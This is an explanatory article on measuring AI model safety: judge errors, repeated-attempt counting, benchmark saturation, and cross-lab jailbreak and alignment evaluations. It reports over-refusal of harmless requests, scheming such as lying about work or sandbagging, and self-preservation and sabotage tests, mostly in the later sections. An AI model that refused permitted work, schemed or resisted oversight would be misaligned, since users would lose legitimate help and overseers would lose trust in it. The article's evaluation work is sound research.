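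A system that fails on 1% of attempts has about a 98% chance of failing at least once in 392 independent attempts. It would be "99% safe" if the tester counts single answers and "2% safe" if the tester counts any failure in the 392 attempts against it.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison of two jailbreak methods. Huang and colleagues had tested the methods on Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model, and reported success rates of 0.31 for an existing method and 0.89 for their own. The existing method got one answer to each request. The new one collected eight answers at each of 49 settings of the sampling temperature and similar controls, and a scoring model picked the most harmful-looking of the 392 answers for the judge. The comparison does not show that the new method is better, because the two rates measure success over different numbers of attempts.

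Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of repetition alone by running two Llama 2 models on the same 100 requests, with 49 answers per request at every setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Most of the apparent benefit of changing the settings came from combining more varied answers with many attempts.

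They also repeated Chu and colleagues' test of Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak, where the published success rate was 31% for one attempt. With 50 attempts per request at a very high temperature, the rate was 83%, close to the 88% reported for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Many of the requests were also harmless, so the 83% reflects the counting rule more than danger.

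Two systems with the same one-attempt score can have very different scores when each request is tried many times. Suppose Alder's system always fails on 10 of 100 requests and never on the others, while Birch's has an independent 10% chance of failing on each attempt at any request. Both fail on 10% of single attempts. After 50 attempts per request, the share of requests with at least one failure is still 10% for Alder but over 99% for Birch. A reader cannot convert a one-attempt score into a many-attempt score without knowing how failures are spread across requests.

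Repetition also magnifies judge errors. If a system never gives a harmful answer but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers at random, an attack that makes 392 attempts per request will have a measured success rate of 98%. With a false-flag rate of 0.1%, the measured rate would still be 32%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem in an attack that can make up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, that attack had the highest success rate of those tested before the researchers corrected for false flags, and the lowest afterward.

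The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the danger. A single attempt reasonably models someone who asks an ordinary question and might receive a harmful answer. A determined attacker can keep trying, so a test with many attempts better represents that threat. Gray Swan's 8.5% success rate against GPT-6 Astra, for example, is for up to 15 attempts per scenario. If every scenario were equally difficult, that would be about 0.6% per attempt. A company could publish either figure as an attack success rate.

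Testers can also differ in how they combine results across attacks and subjects. If one jailbreak works on half the requests and another works on the other half, the best single jailbreak has a 50% success rate, but an attacker who can choose between them succeeds every time. If a system fails on 1% of 900 requests about fraud and 11% of 100 requests about weapons, its failure rate is 2% when every request counts equally and 6% when each subject counts equally.

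### Checking and correcting the figures

The most direct remedy for judge error is to have people label a sample of each system's answers and publish the judge's TPR and FPR for that system. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend this and note that jailbreak studies rarely do it. A tester can then rearrange the earlier formula to estimate the true failure rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

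The corrected rate is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50 for Alder and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50 for Birch, so the correction removes the false difference. Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval and a way to choose which answers people should label.

According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close together, because the formula then divides by a small number. Using one set of human labels for several models assumes that the judge makes the same errors on all of them, which was not true of Alder and Birch. The formula also can't correct the results of a judge that reports no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, points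 out that a reported failure rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people have checked some answers independently.

Measuring the failure rate of a very safe system requires a large human-checked sample. Suppose a judge flags 4% of a system's answers and catches 90% of the harmful ones. People check 200 safe answers and find that the judge wrongly flagged four, a false positive rate of 2%. The corrected failure rate is 2.3%, but the margin of error on the false positive rate alone means it could be anywhere from about 0.1% to more than 4%. A sample of that size could not show whether a system that scores 98% is safer than one that scores 97%. The 200 safe answers also cannot be used to estimate how many harmful answers the judge misses, and a random sample from a very safe system would contain few harmful answers.

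*A Coin Flip for Safety* had people check only the flagged answers, which saves time but corrects only for false flags. Of the 58 answers that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, 13 were harmful. Removing the false flags would lower the tool's measured rate of harmful answers from 5.6% to 1.3%, which is further from the human-graded rate of 4.6%. Testers therefore also need to check some of the answers that the judge did not flag.

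Adding more judges is a less reliable remedy. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that a carefully chosen panel agreed better with people and was harder to mislead, although apologies and other surface features still affected it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that its judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong on some requests. The study had more success keeping only the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate, which raised average accuracy to 70%. But a benchmark restricted to answers that are easy to judge may leave out subtle kinds of harm.

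Differences in counting are easier to fix, because the tester already has the information. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends stating what counts as success, whether a percentage refers to single answers or to requests with at least one success, and how the tester averaged the results. Testers should make the same number of attempts on every system they compare. Anyone who proposes a new jailbreak should show that it beats sending the plain request the same number of times. If the tester keeps the verdict on every attempt, others can recalculate the score for one attempt or for 50, which they usually cannot do from a single published percentage.

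## Why scores bunch at the top and what that hides

Leading models can get nearly identical scores even when one group tests them all with the same questions, the same judges and the same way of counting failures. For example, most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1 on HELM Safety, a suite run by a Stanford research centre. Stanford HAI, which reports these scores, suggests that current tests may be too coarse to distinguish the leaders.

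### What goes into a HELM Safety score

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combines five existing benchmarks and reports results for 24 models. BBQ tests for social bias, and HarmBench tests for compliance with harmful requests. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 blunt requests, on subjects such as self-harm and child abuse, that any model should refuse. Anthropic Red Team consists of messages people wrote to try to get harmful answers from Anthropic's early models. XSTest combines harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a running computer program.

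According to Stanford AIMS Lab's data page *HarmBench*, HELM sends the HarmBench requests to the model unmodified, whereas the original benchmark applies 16 attack methods to them. A HELM score on HarmBench therefore describes how a model handles plain requests. Kaiyom and colleagues found that scores were about 26% lower on average when they added one type of automated jailbreak.

The BBQ score is the share of correct answers. On the other four benchmarks, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B rate each answer, and HELM averages their ratings. Kaiyom and colleagues rejected Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge partly because it failed to grade 27% of one model's HarmBench answers. It tended to refuse to grade more harmful answers, so leaving out the ungraded ones could have made weak models look safer.

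The overall score is the plain mean of the five benchmark results, so each benchmark counts equally, whatever its size. In the newer version of the suite, one SimpleSafetyTests request can change a model's overall score by 0.2 percentage points, while one of the 999 BBQ questions can change it by only 0.02.

Stanford HAI's chart only partly supports its description of the results. Of the 37 models from 2024 and 2025, 25 score at least 0.90, so "most" is correct. Stanford HAI also describes the gap between the highest and lowest scorers as very narrow, but the 2024 models range from 0.63 to 0.98. Four models from 2025 score below 0.90, with Grok 4 the lowest at 0.84. Older models don't always score lower, since the chart's only two models from 2023 score 0.85 and 0.87, both above Grok 4. The bunching is mainly among the leaders, with nine of the 21 models from 2025 at 0.95 or above.

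A later version of the suite, 1.17.0, covers 81 models, and Stanford AIMS Lab marks all five benchmarks in it as saturated. HELM, the software behind the suite, entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. GPT-6 Astra and other models released since then may therefore never get an official score.

### How differences disappear from the total

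Scores on the individual benchmarks differ much more than the totals. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists the individual scores and the totals for version 1.16.0. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, looked for results for eight developers and found them for six. HELM had not tested the models from Z.ai and Alibaba.

| Model | Average | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | Anthropic Red Team | XSTest |
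|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Grok 4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

HarmBench scores run from 0.40 to 0.98, while no model scores below 0.92 on any of the other four benchmarks. Without HarmBench, the averages would run from about 0.95 to 0.98, and Grok 4 would trail GPT-5 by 3.5 points instead of 14. The four easier benchmarks make up 80% of the average, so a 58-point gap on HarmBench adds only about 12 points to the gap between averages.

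Easy items also push scores together within a single benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 900 of which almost any model would pass. Alder's and Birch's systems both pass those 900. On the other 100, Alder's system passes 90 and Birch's passes 60. Their scores are 99% and 96%, although Birch's system failed four times as many of the items that could distinguish them.

A few items can provide most of the information about how models rank. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) chose items one at a time for each model, based on its earlier answers. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 items, six items per model produced a ranking that correlated at 0.91 with the full ranking. But each comparison covered ten randomly chosen models, both strong and weak, and six items that can separate good models from poor ones may not be enough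 to separate the top two.

Averaging can also cancel out opposite weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is six points behind GPT-5 on HarmBench and two points ahead on BBQ, but their overall scores differ by only one point. This can happen within one benchmark too. If Alder's system refuses 18 of the harmless requests in XSTest and Birch's complies with 18 of the harmful ones, both get 432 of 450 items right and score 96%. Alder's errors would annoy its users, while Birch's might help someone commit a crime.

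Broad grades can hide differences as well. AILuminate, the shared industry benchmark, grades systems on five levels from "Poor" to "Excellent". Stanford HAI lists Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large as "Very Good" when tested with external safeguards, but a reader can't tell from the grade which of them failed least often. If a grade covered failure rates from 0.1% to 1%, two systems with that grade could differ tenfold, while systems at 0.9% and 1.1% would get different grades. Still, a broad grade can be less misleading than a precise percentage if the test has too few items to support the decimal places.

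### How many items it takes to separate two scores

Suppose Alder's system scores 97% and Birch's 98% on 400 items, which is the size of HarmBench in the newer version of HELM. Alder's system failed 12 items and Birch's failed eight. If each company had drawn its own random sample of 400 requests, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be

1.96 × √[(0.97 × 0.03 + 0.98 × 0.02) / 400] ≈ 0.022.

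The margin of error on the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, more than twice the observed difference of one point. The companies would need about 1,900 items each to shrink the margin to one point. Even then, if the true difference were one point, they would fail to detect it about half the time. To detect it in 80% of tests, they would need about 3,800 items each.

A shared benchmark gives both systems the same items, which often makes the comparison more precise. Only the items that one system passes and the other fails help show which is safer. In the best case for Birch, its eight failures are all among Alder's 12, and the systems differ on four items, all in Birch's favour. This is still weak evidence, because four coin tosses would all land the same way one time in eight. If the systems failed entirely different items, the split would be 12 to eight, and 20 coin tosses would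 produce a split at least that uneven about half the time.

These calculations treat the items as a random sample of the requests that matter. But many benchmarks contain groups of similar items, and a system that fails one item in a group will often fail the others, so the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

### Scores as failure rates

Small gaps between scores near the top look much larger as failure rates. Spagliardi and colleagues give the example of two models that score 95.7% and 99.9% on the 1,000 items they used from Anthropic Red Team. The scores differ by 4.2 points, but the failure rates are 4.3% and 0.1%, a 43-fold difference. On a million similar requests, the first model would fail about 43,000 times and the second about 1,000. The harm would also depend on how often people send such requests.

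The ratio is less certain than the gap because the safer model failed only one of the 1,000 items, and a model with a somewhat higher or lower true failure rate could easily do the same. Allowing for chance, the true ratio could be anywhere from about seven to more than 1,000. A single mistake by the judge could also double the safer model's failures or reduce them to zero. The first model is almost certainly less safe on these requests, but 43 is a very rough estimate of the ratio.

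Failure rates can also make a difference look large when there may be none. Alder's 3% is one and a half times Birch's 2%, which makes Birch's advantage sound substantial, but 400 items are too few to reliably separate them. The numbers of failures and items are more informative than either percentage because readers can use them to calculate both the ratio and its uncertainty.

### Item response theory

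A raw score counts every item equally, so failing a request that almost every model handles safely lowers the score no more than failing one that most models get wrong. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how hard each item is and how well it separates models. Spagliardi and colleagues applied it to six safety benchmarks. They took the answers for AIR-Bench 2024, Anthropic Red Team, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests from HELM, and tested 29 models themselves on SafetyBench and the biology questions in WMDP.

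They counted each answer as safe or unsafe, and modelled the chance of a safe answer as

P(safe) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

- θ (theta) is the model's estimated level of safety on that benchmark. It has no fixed maximum.
- *b* is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as θ. A model whose θ equals *b* has a 50% chance of answering safely.
- *a* is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of a safe answer rises with θ. For a model one unit above the item's difficulty, the chance is 62% if *a* is 0.5 and 88% if *a* is 2.
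- σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Two models with θ values of 1.19 and 6.06 have a 98.5% and a 99.99% chance of answering safely on an easy item with a difficulty of −3 and *a* = 1, so the item barely separates them. On a hard item with a difficulty of 3 and the same *a*, their chances are 14% and 96%.

Those two values of θ are the lowest and highest among the models that scored above 95% on Anthropic Red Team. Of the 77 models tested, 67 scored that high, which is why the raw scores look so similar. On HarmBench, 19 of the 77 scored between 95% and 100%, and their θ values also varied widely.

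No model scored above 95% on AIR-Bench 2024, SafetyBench or WMDP's biology questions. These benchmarks leave more room for higher scores, but this doesn't always make them better tests of safety. On WMDP, where correct answers count as unsafe, a model that guessed every answer at random would get a safety score of only about 75%. A model would have to refuse or deliberately choose wrong answers to get near 100%.

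Much of the spread in θ comes from using a different scale, not from new information about the models. The natural logarithm of a score's odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], also stretches out differences near 100%. Without any estimates of item difficulty, it turns 95.7% and 99.9% into 3.1 and 6.9, a gap of 3.8, compared with a gap in θ of 4.9 between the ends of the group. On all six benchmarks, θ ranked the models in almost the same order as their raw scores, with correlations of at least 0.97. The method does add a way to separate models that failed the same number of items, since failing an item with high discrimination lowers θ more.

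Estimates of θ are least certain for the safest models. The information that one item gives about θ is

*I* = *a*² × P(safe) × [1 − P(safe)].

With *a* = 1, an item that a model has a 50% chance of answering safely gives 0.25 units of information. An item with a 99.9% chance gives about 0.001, or 250 times less, because the tester already knows what will almost certainly happen. The standard error of θ, which describes its likely error, is

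SE = 1 / √(1 + sum of *I* over all items).

The 1 in this formula comes from Spagliardi and colleagues' assumption, before looking at a model's answers, that θ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 identical items with *a* = 1. The 95% margin of error on θ is about ±0.3 for a model with a 95.7% chance of a safe answer on each item, and about ±1.4 for a model with a 99.9% chance. Two models at the 99.9% level would need θ values about two units apart before a tester could be reasonably confident that one was safer.

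Real items vary, so these margins only illustrate the problem. They suggest that the difference between θ values of 1.19 and 6.06 is real, but that many models near the top may be impossible to rank. The formula also makes the margins too narrow, because it treats each item's difficulty and discrimination as known when both are estimated from the same limited set of models.

The starting assumption matters most for models that score at or near the maximum. If a model answers every item safely, a higher θ always fits its answers better, so the answers alone give no finite estimate. The assumption keeps the estimate finite by pulling it towards 0. It also implies that nearly all models should have a θ between −3 and 3, so a value of 6.06 suggests that the assumption does not fit the safest models well. A different assumption could noticeably change their values.

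Some independent evidence suggests that this kind of model describes HELM's results. Stanford AIMS Lab fitted a simpler version, in which all items have the same discrimination, to 80% of the answers on two of the benchmarks and used it to predict the rest. Its *XSTest* and *BBQ* pages both report an accuracy measure of about 0.90, meaning that for a randomly chosen pair of held-out answers, one correct and one incorrect, the fitted model gave the correct one a higher probability of being correct about 90% of the time. However, the model could do this largely by learning which items are hard, without estimating the safest models' θ precisely.

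Like an average, a single θ can also hide weaknesses. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may resist direct harmful requests but be vulnerable to prompt injection, and that models often do better on some subjects than others. They also counted an answer as safe only if the judge gave it the highest rating, so a slightly flawed answer lowered θ as much as a dangerous one.

### Measuring saturation

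Readers can also ask whether a benchmark still separates the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level that seems achievable. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that level, the benchmark has stagnated, and the scores of better models may spread out again.

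Their saturation index compares the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅. For a benchmark with *n* items, it first estimates the uncertainty in the difference:

SE = √{[*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / √*n*}.

The index is then

*S* = exp{−[(*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE]²}.

It is 1 if the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to the uncertainty. Akhtar and colleagues call values of 0.7 and above high, and 0.9 and above very high. They divide by √*n* instead of *n*, which treats a test of 400 items as if it had only 20, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results.

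This choice has a large effect. If the best model scores 98% and the fifth best 97% on 400 items, the index is 0.96 (very high). With the full 400 items in the formula, it would be 0.44 (moderate). In the study, switching to the full number of items left only 18% of the benchmarks in the same category, although their order from least to most saturated stayed similar (correlation 0.92). The index is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

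The index also does not depend on how high the scores are. It uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so five models that all scored 40% would get an index of 1. A safety benchmark on which every leading model failed most of the items would count as highly saturated, even though the result would be alarming.

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 text benchmarks, mostly of abilities such as reasoning and programming. Saturation was high or very high in 29 of them, including 14 where it was very high. The share with high saturation was 43% among benchmarks up to two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, but the trend with age alone was not statistically significant. When the researchers considered many properties together, age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but this is partly a result of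 the formula, because having more items reduces the uncertainty and gives any gap in scores more weight.

Keeping the questions private did not seem to help prevent saturation, a finding relevant to developers' preference for private safety tests. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a benefit. Open-ended questions were no more resistant to saturation than multiple-choice ones. Benchmarks written by experts resisted it better than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger and harder tests, regular updates and published margins of error.

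Stanford AIMS Lab can reasonably mark HarmBench as saturated, even though well-known models score from 0.40 to 0.98 on it, because the index focuses on the top five. With 19 models above 95%, the benchmark may not show which is safest. Buyers can still use it to tell the leaders from the rest. For example, it shows that GPT-5 handled these requests much more safely than Grok 4 did.

### Whether high scores reflect real progress

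Models may also score alike because they have all learned to handle the requests in the test. Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as good news when a valid test shows that models have mastered a task. Models could master refusing blunt requests for bomb-making instructions, for example. A benchmark of such requests could then no longer rank them, but there is no reason to expect a well-trained model to fail occasionally.

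HELM's results partly support this reading. In 2024, Kaiyom and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B each complied with a SimpleSafetyTests request to write an email persuading strangers to send money. A year later, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored 1.00 on that benchmark. On HarmBench, GPT-4o scored 0.83 in the 2024 results and GPT-5 scored 0.98 in 2025. The number of HarmBench items in HELM has risen from 321 to 400 since the first version, so the size of that improvement is uncertain.

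Progress has not been uniform. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.98 on HarmBench in 2024, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.92 in 2025. Some of the improvement in other models' scores may come from contamination. If the leading models still refused nearly all of a new set of similar requests, their high scores would be good evidence of progress on simple harmful requests, but not on disguised requests or multi-step agent tasks.

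A test that the best models have mastered is still useful as a minimum standard. Grok 4 scored 0.92 on SimpleSafetyTests in 2025, when four of the other five models in the Future of Life Institute's table scored 0.98 or higher. The test's 100 prompts can still reveal a model that mishandles requests it should clearly refuse, even though they can no longer separate GPT-5 from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

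## What tests under the same conditions show

Two companies can publish similar safety scores for systems that behave very differently under attack. An outside tester can look for such differences by sending both systems the same requests and grading the answers the same way. Several groups have done this since 2025 and mostly found modest gaps between the leading models on ordinary harmful requests, but much larger gaps when testers tried to defeat the safeguards.

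### Ordinary requests and deliberate attacks

AILuminate comes from the industry consortium MLCommons and covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime and child exploitation. MLCommons sets most of its five grades by comparing a system with reference systems, so a grade of "Good" doesn't correspond to a fixed failure rate.

In normal use, most systems were rated "Good" or "Very Good". Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, received the same "Very Good" rating without external filters that Claude 3.5 Sonnet received with them. Stanford HAI warns that readers cannot directly compare results with and without filters, because both the models and the conditions differ, so the matching ratings don't make the two equally safe.

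MLCommons also tested systems with jailbreaks, and nearly every system's score fell, some by a full grade or more. But this was a trial version of the test, and MLCommons replaced the systems' names with numbers, so buyers can't tell whose safeguards weakened most.

In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five named chat models the same questions from five benchmarks: BBQ, StrongREJECT, ALERT (harmful requests on 14 subjects), Flames (difficult prompts in Chinese) and SORRY-Bench (instructions a model should refuse). They then tested the models under attack by applying 30 jailbreak methods to each of 100 harmful requests. The figures below are percentages of safe answers.

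| Model | ALERT | Flames | BBQ | SORRY-Bench | StrongREJECT | Average | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92 | 79 | 98 | 92.3 | 96.7 | 91.6 | 54.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86 | 74 | 99 | 88.0 | 93.3 | 88.1 | 41.2 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 95 | 79 | 71 | 90.5 | 75.0 | 82.1 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 90 | 77 | 45 | 92.3 | 96.7 | 80.2 | 33.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 79 | 65 | 70 | 60.7 | 58.3 | 66.6 | 46.4 |

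GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score similarly on the ordinary tests. They average 91.59% and 88.06%, and are never more than six points apart on a single benchmark. The largest gap is on ALERT, where Ma and colleagues used only 100 prompts. With so few prompts, the margin of error on the gap is about nine points, so the result does not establish which model is safer. The StrongREJECT gap may be even weaker evidence. All five scores on that benchmark are exact multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests that the researchers used 60 questions rather than the full set of more than 300 they describe. If so, the gap between the two models amounts to two questions.

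Doubao 1.8 and Qwen3-VL also have similar averages, but Qwen3-VL is 22 points ahead on StrongREJECT and Doubao is 26 points ahead on BBQ. A company choosing a model to help screen job applicants should care about the BBQ gap, while one running a public chatbot may care more about the StrongREJECT gap.

When testers attacked the models, GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini 3 Pro grew from 3.5 points to 13, and Grok 4.1 Fast moved from last place to second. The language of the request also sometimes mattered a lot. With one attack method, 97% of Grok's answers were safe in English and 3% in Chinese.

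However, the size of the fall under attack is uncertain. Ma and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 refused 81% of the time but gave safe answers only 54% of the time. Both figures can be right only if the judge considered more than a quarter of its answers to be unsafe refusals. The other four models show the same pattern. The judge may have made many errors, or Ma and colleagues may have swapped the two columns, in which case GPT-5.2 gave safe answers 81% of the time. The models rank in the same order either way.

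The five models look similar again under a stricter count, which includes only the requests on which a model withstood all 30 attack methods. GPT-5.2 did so on 6 of the 100 requests, Grok on 4, Gemini on 2, and Qwen3-VL and Doubao on none. Someone willing to try all 30 methods could therefore get a harmful answer to almost any of these requests from any of the models.

### The cost of a reliable attack

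In July 2026, FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that measures models' resistance to attack in dollars. For it, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 through their developers' APIs. They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They also assembled 1,500 attacks, mostly from publicly known kinds of jailbreak. A program generated 1,000 of the attacks by combining techniques at random, and an experienced attacker put together the other 500.

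An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one area. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per area and kept only those that worked on at least half. They then tested the remaining attacks on 24 requests and finally on all 72.

| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Universal attacks among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
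|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Readers would have a hard time finding these differences in the companies' own reports. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, reports text safety only as a small change from the previous model. That may be accurate, but readers couldn't learn from it that nearly half of an expert's attacks would work reliably in at least one dangerous area.

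FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), adds that a universal attack on Grok 4.5 in the cyber area alone would cost about $24. It also claims that $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". The technical report does not support the second claim, because it gives $58 as the cost of an attack that works in at least one area. None of the expert's 500 attacks was universal against Grok 4.5 in biology, though its predecessor, Grok 4.3, had been vulnerable to ten of them.

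The dollar figures probably exaggerate how much harder the two strongest models are to attack. With no universal attack found among 1,000, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, compared with 6.3% for Grok 4.5. So such attacks might be only about 16 times rarer, yet the estimated cost is at least 240 times higher. The rest of the gap must come from other parts of the calculation, probably including the price each company charges per request. If so, a company could improve its position by raising its prices. Timm and colleagues found that other ways of estimating cost changed the dollar amounts but not the order of the models.

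Grading errors are unlikely to have changed the order. GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, graded the answers, and people checked a sample of 600 from older or preliminary tests. In that sample, GPT-5.4 mini wrongly flagged 2.3% of the safe answers and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. The miss rate was similar for the models from the two weaker developers, Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%).

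But these misses make the 75% threshold much stricter than it looks. With the average error rates, an attack would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to reach a measured rate of 75%. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low, and the zeros for Claude and GPT do not rule out attacks that work on half the requests. The little evidence available suggests that such partial failures are rare. In random samples of 100 answers each, people initially labelled five of GPT-5.5's answers as harmful, all of which the judge had missed, and none of Claude Opus 4.7's.

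The test conditions also differed slightly. In the first round, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used medium reasoning, while the other two models used high reasoning. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference put the two models that did best at a disadvantage.

The test also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which can be more powerful, and did not check whether the harmful answers were technically correct. The costs apply to someone who has FAR.AI's tools. FAR.AI also does red-teaming of frontier models (attacking them to find weaknesses), and showed the companies an unredacted version of the report before publication. This gives FAR.AI useful experience, but also means it deals with the companies it ranks. All four developers have since released newer models.

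### Harmful answers and needless refusals

FAR.AI counted harmful answers but not needless refusals. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of risks to national security and public safety, measures both. Each of its 500 public harmful prompts has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic. For example, the counterpart to a request for a plan to repeat a crime might be a request for a history of that crime.

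Experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each harmful prompt, asking whether a response contains specific usable information. Three models (o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) vote on every question. A response's risk score is the percentage of questions that get a majority yes, so two out of five gives a score of 40. The tested model's overall risk score is the average over all harmful prompts, and its over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts it declines. Lower is better for both.

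| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1 |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 18.1 | 5.2 |
| o1 | 19.4 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 24.8 | 1.9 |
| o3-mini | 30.1 | 5.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.4 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 61.7 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 0.5 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku and o3-mini had nearly the same risk score, but Haiku refused more than twice as many harmless requests. A test of harmful requests alone would not have shown this difference. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both refused fewer than 2% of harmless requests, yet Gemini's risk score was two and a half times as high. A model can therefore have a fairly low risk score without refusing many harmless requests, although the models with the lowest scores in this table did refuse more of them.

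Two models with the same risk score could pose different risks. A score of 50 could mean that a model fully answered half the requests and refused the rest, or that it gave half of the dangerous information every time. The three judges are also ranked themselves or closely related to ranked models, but a majority vote limits how much one judge can favour its own family. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the judges, still ranked near the bottom.

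Refusals also affect how often models give false information. OpenAI (2025) compared its models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on factual questions, without web access. The Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer and gave more correct answers, but also more false ones. On SimpleQA, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models.

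Suppose Alder's model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while Birch's answers all 100 and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. The two are equally reliable when they answer. If a wrong answer costs *k* times as much as a right one is worth, then

net value = right answers − *k* × wrong answers.

This comes to 15(1 − *k*) for Alder and 50(1 − *k*) for Birch. Birch's model is better if *k* is less than 1, as it may be for someone looking for ideas to check later, and Alder's is better if *k* is more than 1, as it usually would be for questions about drug doses. Alder could publish its low number of false answers and Birch its high number of correct ones, and each would appear to have the safer or more useful model. OpenAI notes that all the models did extremely well when they could search the web, so the choice matters mainly when they can't.

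### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

OpenAI's comparison was half of an exchange with Anthropic. In the summer of 2025, each company ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. The OpenAI models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All of the models in the exchange now have successors. Each company relaxed some of its API filters so that the other could complete its tests. The results therefore describe the models more than the products people used.

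OpenAI tested whether models follow a system prompt when a user contradicts it, resist jailbreaks, invent facts, and scheme. The Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following the system prompt but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. To test for scheming, which includes models lying about their work or deliberately doing badly on a test, OpenAI ran 13 scenarios 100 times each and found almost no difference between the two developers' models.

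Anthropic focused on models' behavior in long, simulated situations. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) used a Claude model to play the user and another to grade the conversations. They looked at help with misuse, excessive agreement with users, whistleblowing, self-preservation and the ability to carry out sabotage unnoticed.

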